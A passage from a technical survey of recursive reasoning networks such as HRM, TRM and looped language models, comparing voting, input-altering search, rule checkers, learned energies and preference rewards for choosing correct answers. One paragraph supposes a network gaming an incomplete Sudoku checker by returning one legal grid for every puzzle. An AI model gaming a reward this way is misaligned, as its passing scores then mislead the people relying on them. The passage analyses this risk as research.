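HRM and TRM are deterministic, so running either twice on the same puzzle gives the same answer. The simplest way to make the runs differ is to randomize the starting state. *C-voting* (2026) runs a network from many random starts and uses the decoder's confidence to pick an answer. This worked well for networks trained with random starts. HRM trains from a single fixed start, and with random ones its runs stayed too similar or became unstable, which limited the gain. Ren and Liu had similar trouble when they disturbed HRM's state directly. HRM sometimes solved a puzzle it had failed before, but they found no consistent way to make this work.

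Relabelling the digits of a Sudoku, for example by exchanging every 3 and 7, gives an equally valid puzzle, and reversing the relabelling in its solution gives the solution to the original. HRM represents each digit by its own learned vector, and nothing in its architecture makes the digits interchangeable, so it processes the relabelled grid as a new puzzle. Although it was trained on relabelled puzzles, it often solves one version and fails another.

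This only works because the network has failed to learn the symmetry fully. Let Φ be a restatement and P the matching rearrangement of the latent state. A network is equivariant under Φ if

F(Pz; Φ(x)) = P F(z; x)

for every state z. If P also leaves the starting state unchanged, every state in the restated run is a rearranged copy of the corresponding state in the original run. The answers then translate back to the same grid, and they agree whether that grid is right or wrong.

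Some newer networks have this property by design. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) built a network that is guaranteed to give the same solution however the digits are relabelled, and it outperformed earlier recursive reasoners on 9×9 Sudoku. The network in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) is exactly equivariant to permitted rearrangements of rows, columns or blocks, but not to relabelling of digits. A vote over relabelled digits would therefore add nothing to the first network, nor would a vote over rearranged rows add anything to the second. Handling a symmetry better thus improves the network's ability to solve puzzles but removes one way to test its answers.

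### Augmented HRM

Ren and Liu combined three changes into a method they call Augmented HRM. The first, which they call data mixing, adds partly solved copies of the puzzles to the training data, as described earlier. The second runs the network on nine relabelled versions of each test puzzle. The third uses ten checkpoints, copies of the network saved about 1,000 steps apart during the second half of training.

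The final majority vote includes only the runs that HRM's halting mechanism stopped by the depth limit. The other runs count as failures. The result therefore depends on the learned halting score as well as on agreement between runs.

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme, ordinary training | Sudoku-Extreme, with data mixing | Maze-Hard, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
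| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% | 92.1% |
| Restated puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% | 93.3% |

On Sudoku, the changes help more together than their separate gains would suggest. Data mixing adds 4.9 percentage points to a single run but 11.5 points when the method already uses restatements and several checkpoints. This may be because voting turns a small improvement in individual runs into a large one when, on many puzzles, the correct answer is close to becoming the most common. The table cannot confirm this, because it doesn't show how often each puzzle's runs succeeded.

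Using ten checkpoints helps because they evidently solve rather different sets of puzzles. This is surprising, since all ten come from a single training run and the last might be expected to solve everything the earlier ones could. On mazes, the checkpoints account for nearly all of the gain, while restating the problem adds only 2.2 points, probably because Ren and Liu used just one restatement there, swapping the start and the goal. Two runs that disagree cannot form a majority, so the second run helps mainly when the first does not halt.

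Sghaier and colleagues object that this recipe is less general and less efficient than adding noise. It needs a different training set, a suitable restatement for each type of puzzle, and several saved networks. The 96.9% result also lacks a comparison with choosing among the same runs by halting score alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from agreement.

### Voting where no checker exists

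On ARC-AGI, TRM usually chooses its answer by a vote across 1,000 altered copies of each task, made by permuting colours, rotating or reflecting the grids, and shifting them. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) compared this vote with a single run on the unaltered task and found that it raised accuracy from 29.25% to 40.00% over 400 tasks.

The gain is large, but the most common of 1,000 answers was still wrong on 60% of the tasks. Winning a vote is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct on this benchmark, unless one also considers the size of the win.

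Another experiment by Roye-Azar and colleagues shows how voting can fail when every copy of a task shares an error. TRM receives a learned identifier for each task together with the grids. When the researchers replaced it with a different task's identifier and kept the full vote, accuracy fell to zero. All 1,000 copies had the same wrong identifier, so rotating and recolouring the grids could not correct the error.

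### Input-Conditioned Search

Shi and colleagues extend the idea of changing the puzzle. In their method, Input-Conditioned Search, the network also tries out guesses, as a person might pencil a digit into a Sudoku and see what follows. The search can run on Sudoku without a verifier.

1. Run the network on the original puzzle for up to 20 updates. If the halting score ends above zero, return the answer.
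2. Otherwise, find the cells where the decoder's two highest-scoring symbols are closest. Write a tentative entry into one of them, using a symbol other than the one the network currently predicts. Make up to six altered puzzles in this way, each with a different entry.
3. Run the network on each altered puzzle for 16 updates, always from the usual starting state and never from the state that failed. Accept an answer if its halting score is above zero.
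4. If none passes, rank the altered puzzles. The best are those whose answers overrule the fewest tentative entries. Ties go first to answers that leave the printed clues unchanged, and then to the higher halting score.
5. Keep the best three and add another tentative entry to each, making up to six new versions of each one. The search may examine 24 altered puzzles in all, so it can use up its allowance in two rounds.
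6. If there is still no accepted answer, drop the tentative entries and try up to 32 restatements of the original puzzle. For Sudoku, these relabel digits, rearrange rows, columns and blocks, or swap rows with columns. Run each for 16 updates from a fresh start and translate the answer back.

The last stage has its own stopping rule. In the Sudoku experiments, it returns the answer from a restatement with a halting score above zero. If there is none, it returns an answer that at least two restatements share, and if no answer is shared, the one with the highest score. On Tapa and Heyawake, the search instead keeps the highest-scoring candidate found so far. Before returning any answer, the method copies the original clues back into the grid.

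The method therefore makes little use of agreement between runs, falling back on it only for puzzles it could not settle any other way. Its results were the best on average in Shi and colleagues' comparison, but they are better evidence for varying the problem than for counting votes.

### What each part contributes

Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately with one trained TRM on 49,152 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. These are the results without a verifier.

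| Version | Accuracy | Average updates per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle only | 87.85% | 20.0 |
| With restatements | 98.82% | 63.6 |
| With tentative entries | 99.75% | 58.8 |
| With both | 99.81% | 59.8 |
| With both, entries in random cells | 99.78% | 59.4 |
| With both, random cells and random digits | 98.81% | 58.8 |

Tentative entries improve accuracy more than restatements do. The network gets about 580 of the puzzles wrong with restatements alone, about 120 with tentative entries alone, and about 90 with both. Choosing the cells for tentative entries at random lowers accuracy by only 0.03 points. With random digits, however, accuracy is no better than without tentative entries, so the decoder's second choices must contain useful information about the solution.

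In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues added one digit to each of the 4,320 failed Sudoku puzzles described earlier and ran the network for 512 updates from a fresh start. For the last two rows of the table, they used the known solution to choose the digits, which a user without a solution could not do.

| Digit written into one cell | Correct afterwards, settled failures | Correct afterwards, moving failures |
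|---|---|---|
| Network's own proposal, and correct | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Network's own proposal, but wrong | 10.1% | 0.09% |
| Correct digit in a cell already right | 49.1% | 26.2% |
| Wrong digit in a cell already right | 14.2% | 2.9% |

Writing in a correct digit helps far more than writing in a wrong one, so the content of the entry matters. But writing in a digit the network already had right rescued nearly half of the runs on settled failures. Such an entry corrects no mistake, although it does present the digit as certain. A wrong digit can also lead to the right solution, because the network doesn't have to keep a tentative entry in its answer.

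The network recovered from settled failures only when it started fresh. When it continued from the failed state with the same altered puzzles, it never reached the correct answer, even when the new digit was correct. In 98.3% of these continued runs, the state settled again on the same wrong answer.

### How a changed input removes a wrong fixed point

The tanh example from earlier can explain both the rescues and the failures. Add a number b that stands for the change to the puzzle:

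z ← tanh(2z + b)

Positive states still decode to the correct answer and negative states to the wrong one. At a fixed point, z = tanh(2z + b), which rearranges to

b = artanh(z) − 2z

For negative z, the right-hand side reaches its maximum of about 0.533 at z = −1/√2 (about −0.707), where its slope, 1/(1 − z²) − 2, is zero. If b is larger than this maximum, there is no negative fixed point.

| b | Wrong attractor | Unstable fixed point | Correct attractor |
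|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0 | 0.958 |
| 0.3 | −0.908 | −0.311 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | −0.585 | 0.986 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.989 |

As b rises, the wrong attractor and the unstable fixed point move towards each other. They meet when b is about 0.533 and then both vanish, which is called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. At b = 0.6, even when a run starts at the old wrong attractor, its state moves slowly past the place where the two points met, becomes positive at the twelfth update, and then quickly approaches the correct attractor.

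A smaller change can be enough to correct a run that starts afresh. The unstable fixed point, which separates the two basins, is at 0 when b = 0, so a run from −0.1 ends on the wrong answer. At b = 0.3 it has moved to −0.311, and a run from −0.1 ends on the correct answer, but a run from the old wrong attractor still ends on the wrong one. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in the settled Sudoku failures, where a fresh run on the altered puzzle often succeeded even though the wrong attractor apparently still existed.

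The example is symmetric, so lowering b below −0.533 removes the correct attractor, and every run then gives the wrong answer. A method that changes the input therefore still needs a way to tell a helpful change from a harmful one.

### Certificates for small Sudoku networks

Shi and colleagues proved that this disappearance happens in trained networks, using six small models for 4×4 Sudoku. They gradually blended the internal representation of the original puzzle into that of the puzzle with one added digit by increasing a parameter λ, which corresponds to b, from 0 to 1. For selected failures, they followed the wrong fixed point as λ increased and looked for a fold.

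Shi and colleagues then checked each fold with interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range guaranteed to contain its true value, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the conclusion. A complete certificate proves that a wrong attractor meets an unstable fixed point at some value of λ, that both vanish just beyond that value, and that both decode to a wrong answer near the fold. They obtained 51 complete certificates, 42 for correct added digits and nine for wrong ones.

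To see what happened next, they started the network at the original wrong state, set λ slightly above the fold and ran 512 updates.

| Added digit | Ended on the correct answer | Ended on another wrong answer | Ended on the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (42 cases) | 31 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong (9 cases) | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Removing a wrong attractor led to the correct answer in 32 of the 51 cases and to a different wrong answer in 17. With a wrong digit, a new wrong answer was by far the most common result. A user who saw only that the old answer had disappeared could not tell these outcomes apart.

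The certificates don't show how common such folds are, because Shi and colleagues selected the failures, used the known solution to choose some digits, and searched 264 cases with correct digits to obtain the 42 certificates. They also found numerical evidence of folds in full-size Sudoku and maze networks, but no proof. In one Sudoku case, the wrong fixed point vanished at one fold, but its branch turned back at a second fold, and a wrong attractor still existed for the fully altered puzzle. In three other cases they found no fold.

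### What agreement between restatements is worth

Shi and colleagues' tests of restatements give a rough estimate of how much agreement should raise confidence in a Sudoku answer. They rearranged the rows, columns and blocks of each puzzle in eight ways and ran TRM on each version from a fresh start. On 444 puzzles that TRM had already solved, 99.5% of these runs ended on the correct answer again. On the 239 settled failures, 35.4% of the runs reached the correct answer at some point, so at most 64.6% can have kept to the original wrong one. By the odds formula given earlier, one agreeing restatement multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least 0.995/0.646, or about 1.5.

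The eight restatements are far from independent, because 46% of the settled failures stayed wrong under all eight. If they were independent, unanimous agreement would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by more than 30, but the measurements show only that the factor is at least about 2. The real factor is probably larger, since wrong runs can also disagree with one another, and these failures were left over from a very long search and are unusually hard to correct. Even so, treating the restatements as independent could greatly overstate the evidence.

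Restating a problem also requires knowing that an answer is valid for the original exactly when its restated form is valid for the restated problem, or V(Φ(x), Φ(y)) = V(x, y). People know which rearrangements of a Sudoku puzzle preserve validity because they know the rules, and anyone who knows the rules could write a checker.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because one can know a symmetry without knowing the rules. In ARC-AGI the rule is hidden, but permuting the colours in the same way in every grid of a task, including the examples, gives an equivalent task whatever the rule is. Finding restatements that also resemble the network's training data is more difficult. An arbitrary code for the symbols would preserve the answer too, but a network that wasn't trained on the code would probably produce nonsense.

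Rewording a request may not be enough either. *Model Capability Dominates* describes an effort to make a language model's errors less correlated by assigning a different strategy to each attempt, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, and concludes that this does not work. Restated puzzles help recursive reasoners because the network responds to them quite differently. On the Sudoku failures, TRM's first update on a rearranged puzzle typically differed from the original update by 26% of the original's size, even after Shi and colleagues undid the rearrangement.

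Input-Conditioned Search also partially checks answers when selecting one. Its ranking prefers answers that keep the printed clues, as any correct answer must. Shi and colleagues do not count this as using a verifier, because it compares the answer only with the input and never tests rows, columns or blocks. In their ablation, every version with tentative entries included this preference, so its share of the gain is unknown.

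The clue check probably has a modest influence, because an answer is normally accepted on its halting score. The check affects only which altered puzzles the search extends and what it falls back on when none passes. It also can be used only when the input already contains part of the answer, as a Sudoku grid or a maze does. An ARC-AGI task leaves the whole output grid blank, so there is nothing to compare.

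## The case for checking against explicit constraints

The residual, the halting score and agreement between runs all come from the network, so one consistent mistake can distort all of them. A rule checker uses only the problem and the proposed answer. If a network settles on the same wrong Sudoku grid from every starting point, with a high halting score each time, the checker still rejects the grid. On this view, the loop only generates candidates, and an external check is needed to identify the correct ones.

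### When checking is easier than solving

In a 9×9 Sudoku, 810 pairs of cells share a row, column or block. A checker compares the two digits in each pair, then compares the grid with the printed clues. Solving a puzzle with 17 clues means searching about 10⁶¹ ways to fill the 64 empty cells. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these quickly, but no known method stays fast in the worst case as boards get larger. The number of pairs to check grows only with about the cube of the board's side.

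*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (2022) argues for learning an energy, a score that is lowest at the correct answer, because this amounts to learning a verifier, which for some problems is easier than learning to produce the answer directly.

In mazes, by contrast, following a proposed path from start to goal confirms that it is valid, but whether it is the shortest depends on the whole maze.

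A short proof that a 111-step maze path is the shortest is possible if someone also supplies a number for every open cell, with 0 at the goal, 111 at the start and a difference of at most 1 between neighbours. Each step can lower the number by at most 1, so no route can take fewer than 111 steps. Breadth-first search from the goal produces these numbers, but it also finds a shortest path. A checker given only the maze and the path therefore needs almost as much computation as a solver.

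### Filtering finished answers

The simplest approach is to check answers against the rules after the loop and return the first one that passes, or no answer if none does.

*Odds Law* applies the odds formula given earlier to such a check. If the checker accepts a correct answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by β/α. An exact checker has α = 0, so every accepted answer is correct, however rarely the network finds one. On the puzzle that TRM solved in eight of 100 noisy runs, a filter would need about 12 runs on average to find a correct answer.

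A filter cannot help when no run finds the solution. That is one reason to put the rules inside the loop, where they can guide the search.

### An energy for a 4×4 Sudoku

In a 4×4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. There are 56 pairs of cells that share a row, column or block. A simple energy counts the pairs with equal digits:

C(y) = Σ [yᵢ = yⱼ], summed over the 56 pairs

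The bracket is 1 when the two digits match and 0 otherwise. The following puzzle has six clues and exactly one solution.

| Row | Clues | Solution | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 · · 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 2 1 3 4 |
| 2 | · · 1 · | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| 3 | · · · 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 1 2 4 3 |
| 4 | 4 3 · · | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |

The wrong grid has no conflict in any row, column or block, so C = 0 for both grids. Its only fault is the 2 in the top left corner, where the puzzle has a 1. (Shi and colleagues caught a trained network making this kind of error.) Adding a term for the clues repairs the energy:

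E(y) = C(y) + μ Σ [yᵢ ≠ xᵢ], summed over the clue cells

Here xᵢ is the printed clue and μ is any positive weight. The wrong grid now has energy μ, and only the solution has energy 0.

The repaired energy identifies the right answer, but a search may not reach it. Restoring the 1 in the corner of the wrong grid creates two conflicts, one with the 1 beside it and one with the 1 in row 3. If μ is below 2, this correction raises the energy, and so does every other change to a single cell. A search that changes one cell at a time and accepts only changes that lower the energy therefore stays at the wrong grid.

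Many methods fix the clue cells in place instead of adding a penalty, which removes that trap but leaves another. With the corner restored, the grid has two conflicts, and no single change lowers the count. Three more changes solve the puzzle, but the first two leave the count at 2, so the search has to accept changes that don't lower it.

A network that outputs probabilities needs a smooth version of C. If p(i, d) is the probability of digit d in cell i, summing p(i, d) p(j, d) over all pairs and digits gives the expected number of conflicts when each cell draws its digit independently. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) uses a different smooth term for 9×9 Sudoku, which adds up each digit's probabilities within a row, column or block and penalises the squared difference from 1. On its own, this term can be zero even when no cell favours any digit, because nine probabilities of 1/9 sum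 to 1. The full energy also compares the grid with the known solution, so it is suitable for training but not for checking a new answer.

### Satisfiability layers and learned energies

Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, put a logic solver inside a neural network. Their layer approximately solves the maximum satisfiability problem, which is to choose true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical clauses as possible. For Sudoku, a typical variable is "this cell contains a 5". The layer learns the clauses from solved puzzles and stores them as a vector sᵢ for each variable i. It also replaces each true-or-false value with a vector vᵢ of length 1, and updates the unknown ones in turn:

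vᵢ ← −gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖, where gᵢ = Σ (sᵢ · sⱼ) vⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

The SATNet layer never updates the variables of the clue cells, so it cannot overwrite a clue. Its updates provably converge to the best solution of the smoothed problem, but that problem is built from the clauses the layer has learned, which may not match the real rules. SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 test puzzles that had about 36 clues on average. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) reports that it solved only 3.2% of harder puzzles with 17 to 34 clues.

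IRED learns an energy function over complete answers and changes its answer step by step to lower the energy. It uses ten versions of the function, from smooth to sharp, and accepts a step only if it lowers the energy. Training also pushes the energy of the true solution below that of corrupted copies. IRED solved 99.4% of the ordinary puzzles and 62.1% of the harder ones. In some failures, it gave an invalid board a lower energy than the correct one. Better minimisation cannot fix such an error, because the correct board does not have the lowest energy.

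Later work has extended learned energies. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training an energy on one constraint, such as one queen per row, and adding up copies of it to cover a whole board. It also describes Energy-Based Transformers, which apply learned energies to language and vision models. *Energy-Based Reasoners* instead puts the energy on the latent state.

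A designer who already has the rules can enforce them exactly. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, add a final layer that sets the answer's variables one at a time, each to the most probable value that the rules still allow. On 30×30 path-finding maps, every output was a valid path, while approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. On Sudoku, however, only 66% of the boards were correct. Because the layer guarantees that an answer obeys the supplied rules, the incorrect boards presumably obeyed them too.

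### Learned rules as a stopping test

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) return to the simple energy of the 4×4 example in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*. Their method, CRAM, learns a penalty for every combination of digits in every pair of cells from 1,000 solved Sudokus, without information about which cells share a row, column or block. In every training run, it learned to penalize only equal digits, and only in the 810 pairs of cells that do share one. Training took 42 milliseconds.

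At test time, CRAM fixes the clues, fills the other cells at random and changes one cell at a time, with some randomness to escape local minima. It stops when the energy falls to the level of the training solutions. Three trained copies ran 1,238,358 searches on Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Of these, 51 ran out of time and none stopped at a wrong grid. When the stopping rules of five looped models, including HRM and TRM, ended a run, the answer was wrong in 0.05% to 3.54% of cases, depending on the model and task.

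CRAM's energy threshold works as a verifier because the costs it learned are exactly the rules of Sudoku. With too few training puzzles, CRAM converged to many incorrect solutions, but it needed only about 30 puzzles, plus 99 transformed copies of each, to reach 98% accuracy. This is good evidence for checking answers against explicit rules, though CRAM learned those rules from solved puzzles.

On mazes, the same kind of energy is a much poorer guide to correctness. CRAM solved every test maze in Maze-Unique, but only because its search starts with every open cell marked as part of the path and then removes dead ends. In every maze that Hoover and colleagues used for development, an empty maze with only the start and goal marked had lower energy than the solution, so choosing the lowest-energy answer would have been a mistake.

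CRAM solved none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, which requires the shortest path. Hoover and colleagues then added one hidden number per cell that falls with distance from the goal, much like the numbers in the shortest-path proof. Each update replaces a cell's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, plus 1 at the goal, divided by a learned constant m greater than 4. This is a contraction with a factor of at most 4/m, so it always converges to the same values. The extended version matched the stored path in 999 of 1,000 test mazes. Convergence is useful here because the designers chose an update whose fixed point reflects distance from the goal.

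### The checker as the only reward

Rules can also replace the stored solutions in training. *Unrolled Policy Iteration for Tiny Recursive Models*, by Behzadian, Daley and colleagues, describes a method called UPI-TRM that trains TRM-style networks on Sudoku using only a checker's score.

1. Start from the puzzle and a partly filled grid.
2. Run the inner loop for n updates from a fresh latent state. From the final state, read an estimate of how much reward will follow and a probability for each possible edit.
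3. Write a digit into one cell. The reward depends on how the checker's score changes.
4. Train the reward estimate on what happened over the next few edits, and use it to find a better way of choosing edits.
5. Move only part of the way towards the new way of choosing, since the estimate may be wrong.

| Puzzles | UPI-TRM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4, 1–4 empty cells | 90.7–93.3% solved | 52% with random edits |
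| 4×4, 6–8 empty cells | 48–57% solved | 0% with standard reinforcement learning |
| 9×9 | 4.0% solved | 0% with standard reinforcement learning |

The 9×9 result has a standard deviation of 4.0 points over three trained copies, so it barely shows that the method can solve such puzzles at all. The program also uses the rules to block edits that break them, leaving about 250 of the 729 possible edits at each step. This restriction probably explains why random edits do so well on the easiest puzzles.

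Behzadian and colleagues also limited how much the inner loop could stretch distances between states. If it is a contraction with factor L, the error in the estimated reward is at most

ε / (1 − γᴷ) + c Lⁿ / (1 − L)

The first term is the error that would remain after unlimited updates. It depends on how inconsistent the settled estimates are (ε), the discount on later rewards (γ) and the number of edits in each training target (K). The second term is the error from stopping after n updates. It shrinks as n grows, and c is a constant.

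In their account, a smaller L makes the estimate settle sooner but restricts what the loop can compute. They trained networks with two inner updates and ran them with 16 at test time. Setting L to 0.9 cut the change in the estimates caused by the extra updates from 0.156 to 0.038, while the solve rate on the easiest puzzles fell from 93.3% to 90.7%. When they used both contraction and a fixed radius for the state, the fixed radius had the larger effect.

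Contraction therefore makes the network's evaluation of a grid depend less on the number of updates, but only the checker links that evaluation to correctness. Behzadian and colleagues did not measure several of the quantities in the bound, and they treat the bound as qualitative guidance.

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, first train a language model on solved examples, then use a checker's verdicts to improve it on tasks that include Sudoku. A second network learns to predict the verdict from unfinished answers, much as a halting score does. Training TRM's halting score on a checker's verdicts could also improve it on Maze-Hard, because a checker would accept every shortest path, not only the stored one.

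Training against a checker also makes any gap in its rules more dangerous. If a Sudoku reward counted only row, column and block conflicts, a network could earn the maximum by returning the same legal grid for every puzzle. *Odds Law* accounts for this by replacing α in its formula with the highest acceptance rate that wrong answers can reach when the network is trained to pass the check. If that rate equals β, passing is no longer evidence of correctness.

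### Checks in a tree of subproblems

*Odds Law* also contains a theorem about recursive decomposition, in which a solver splits a problem into b smaller problems, splits each of those again, and continues for d levels. Suppose that a problem at the bottom is solved correctly with probability p, and that combining correct partial answers succeeds with probability ρ. If errors are independent and nothing is checked, the probability r(d) that the whole answer is correct follows

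r(d) = ρ · r(d − 1)ᵇ, with r(0) = p

With p = 0.55, ρ = 0.9 and b = 3, this probability is 15% after one level, 0.3% after two and less than one in ten million after three.

Checking every node prevents this collapse. If checks keep the probability of error at each of N nodes below η, the whole answer is correct with probability at least 1 − Nη. A tree with four levels of splitting and b = 3 has 121 nodes, so an overall error of 1% allows each node an error of about 0.00008. If each check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4, seven checks per node are enough. This assumes that each check provides new evidence, since repeating the same test would add nothing. Seven checks can also require many extra attempts. If each check accepts 80% of correct answers, all seven accept only 21% of them, and the solver has to retry the rest.

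The theorem does not apply to the loop inside a recursive reasoner, even though both are called "recursive". In a tree, each node has its own subproblem with its own correct answer, and one wrong answer makes the final answer wrong. A latent loop works on the same problem throughout, and later updates can correct an early state that decodes to a wrong answer. Treating the loop as a tree with one branch would give r(d) = ρᵈp, so accuracy would fall with every extra update, but TRM's accuracy on Sudoku usually rises.

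### Missing rules, wrong rules and no rules

A checker can catch only violations of the rules it contains. X-Sudoku adds the rule that each diagonal must contain every digit once, so a checker with only the standard Sudoku rules would accept grids that break it. In an experiment in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a solver that had learned the standard rules from examples solved none of 200 X-Sudoku puzzles. It solved all 200 when it also had rules learned separately from grids in which only the diagonals mattered.

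Extra rules cause the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. The same solver also learned three exclusions that held in its training examples by chance. If it had kept them, they would have ruled out the true solutions to 4.0% of 1,000 test puzzles.

The input can also be wrong. Wang, Donti and colleagues also tested SATNet on pictures of puzzles with handwritten digits. A classifier that recognises each digit with 99.2% accuracy reads all of a puzzle's roughly 36 clues correctly only about 75% of the time. On the other puzzles, even a perfect solver and an exact checker would be working from the wrong clues.

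Translating a problem from ordinary language into logic adds another risk. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies translations that produce the same solver verdict as a reference translation but differ from it in meaning. Comparing verdicts cannot detect these differences, so the study trains a language model to judge whether a translation is faithful. The check therefore still relies on a learned score, but the score applies to the rules instead of the answer.

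Many tasks have no complete set of rules to encode. In ARC-AGI, a solver that writes its guessed rule as a program can test it on the example grids, but there are only two or three of these, and a wrong program may fit them all. A recursive reasoner that outputs only a grid leaves no program to test. People can often tell which of two summaries or pieces of advice is better without being able to write down a test that every good answer must pass.

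## Preference and reward signals where no rule decides correctness

When nobody can write down rules for what makes an answer correct, people's judgements of which answer is better might replace them. This matters most for looped language models, because people could ask these recursive reasoners for summaries and advice as well as arithmetic. But nearly all the evidence so far comes from questions with an answer key.

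### How a language model loops

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. An ordinary model passes through its layers once per token, while a looped model repeats some of them. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text so far into vectors e. A core block R of four layers then starts from random noise and repeatedly updates a state:

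sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. R is an update map like those of the puzzle networks, but it takes text as input instead of a puzzle. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers give it an effective depth of 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token of existing text, varying the number of loops around an average of about 32.

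*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and repeat their whole stack of layers four times unless a small exit gate stops the loop earlier. In its last training stage, the gate learns to continue only if another loop noticeably improves the prediction of the next token. Unlike the halting score, which estimates whether an answer is correct, the gate estimates only whether more computation would help, so it should also stop when the model is stuck on a bad prediction.

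### Settling and extra loops

Geiping and colleagues tested whether Huginn's states settle by running 128 loops on a few example texts and measuring each earlier state's distance from the final one. The states for many tokens converged to a fixed point, while others orbited or drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite a 2026 analysis by Blayney and colleagues that found fixed points for the vast majority of tokens in looped language models.

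A settled state means less here than in a Sudoku network, because it determines only the probabilities for one token. A written answer may take hundreds of tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. If the model writes a false statement, the loop can still settle fully at every later token while the model builds on that statement.

Settling works fairly well as a signal to stop. Geiping and colleagues ended Huginn's loop once its predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing, and its score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. Under this rule, Huginn used 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Zhu and colleagues stopped Ouro when its state changed little, and at moderate budgets its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was within one or two percentage points of its accuracy with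 the trained gate. These tests don't show whether settled answers are more often right.

Running Ouro for more than its four trained loops usually makes it less accurate. The "Thinking" models in the table are versions that Zhu and colleagues trained further to write out long solutions.

| Model and test | 4 loops | 5 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 67.5% | 66.6% | 64.5% |
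| Ouro 2.6B, MMLU | 74.6% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 76.4% | 71.9% | 39.3% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 24.3% |

The larger Thinking model loses about half its accuracy on both olympiad-style tests, probably because small errors at each token add up over a long solution. But Zhu and colleagues also found that responses to harmful requests kept getting safer beyond four loops. Whether extra loops improve an answer can therefore depend on which quality one judges.

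### Fitting a score to comparisons

A preference signal starts with a question x and two answers, A and B. A person or another model picks the better one, and after many such choices one fits a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

*Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the probability that judges choose answer A over answer B as the logistic function of A's score minus B's. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) identifies the assumption behind this formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Judges choose A 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2.

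Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot establish that an answer is good enough. If every run of a network settles on a wrong answer, the preference score still ranks one of them first, whereas a halting score can at least be low for all of them.

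The simplest way to use such a score is to run the loop from several random starts and return the settled answer that scores highest. This does not change the network's fixed points.

The score can also guide training, so that more runs end on answers that judges like. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raises the average score but charges a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible trade-off gives each answer y the probability

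new(y) ∝ old(y) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose 20% of starts lead to a correct answer and 80% to a wrong one, and the correct answer scores 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of the correct answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share rises from 20% to 65%.

In a deterministic loop, training has to do this by moving the boundaries between basins. In the earlier example, z ← tanh(2z + b), changing b moves the boundary. For starts spread evenly between −1 and 1, half end on the positive answer when b = 0, about 66% when b = 0.3, and all of them when b = 0.6, because the negative attractor has disappeared. Training on judges' preferences raises b if they favour the positive answer and lowers it if they favour the negative one. If the positive answer is correct, lowering b can remove its attractor.

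### How much work exists

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to train a looped model on preferences between answers, or to choose among its fixed points using a score fitted to preferences. The nearest work uses other rewards. *LoopRPT* (2026) rewards a looped language model for predicting the actual next piece of text. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) extends the reward to the predictions at intermediate loops, which reinforcement learning normally ignores.

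Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro with answers that a program could check, and found no significant gain. Fast text-generation software requires the same number of loops for every token, which conflicts with the exit gate because the gate lets that number vary. Training with four loops every time ran normally but did not help, perhaps because these small models had little left to gain after their earlier fine-tuning.

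### Latent Thinking Optimization

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) is the most detailed study of a learned reward for a looped language model. It tests whether the path of Huginn's latent state over 32 loops reveals that an answer will be wrong. In a plot of 100 runs on the same problem, the paths to correct answers were fairly compact, while those to incorrect answers were more scattered.

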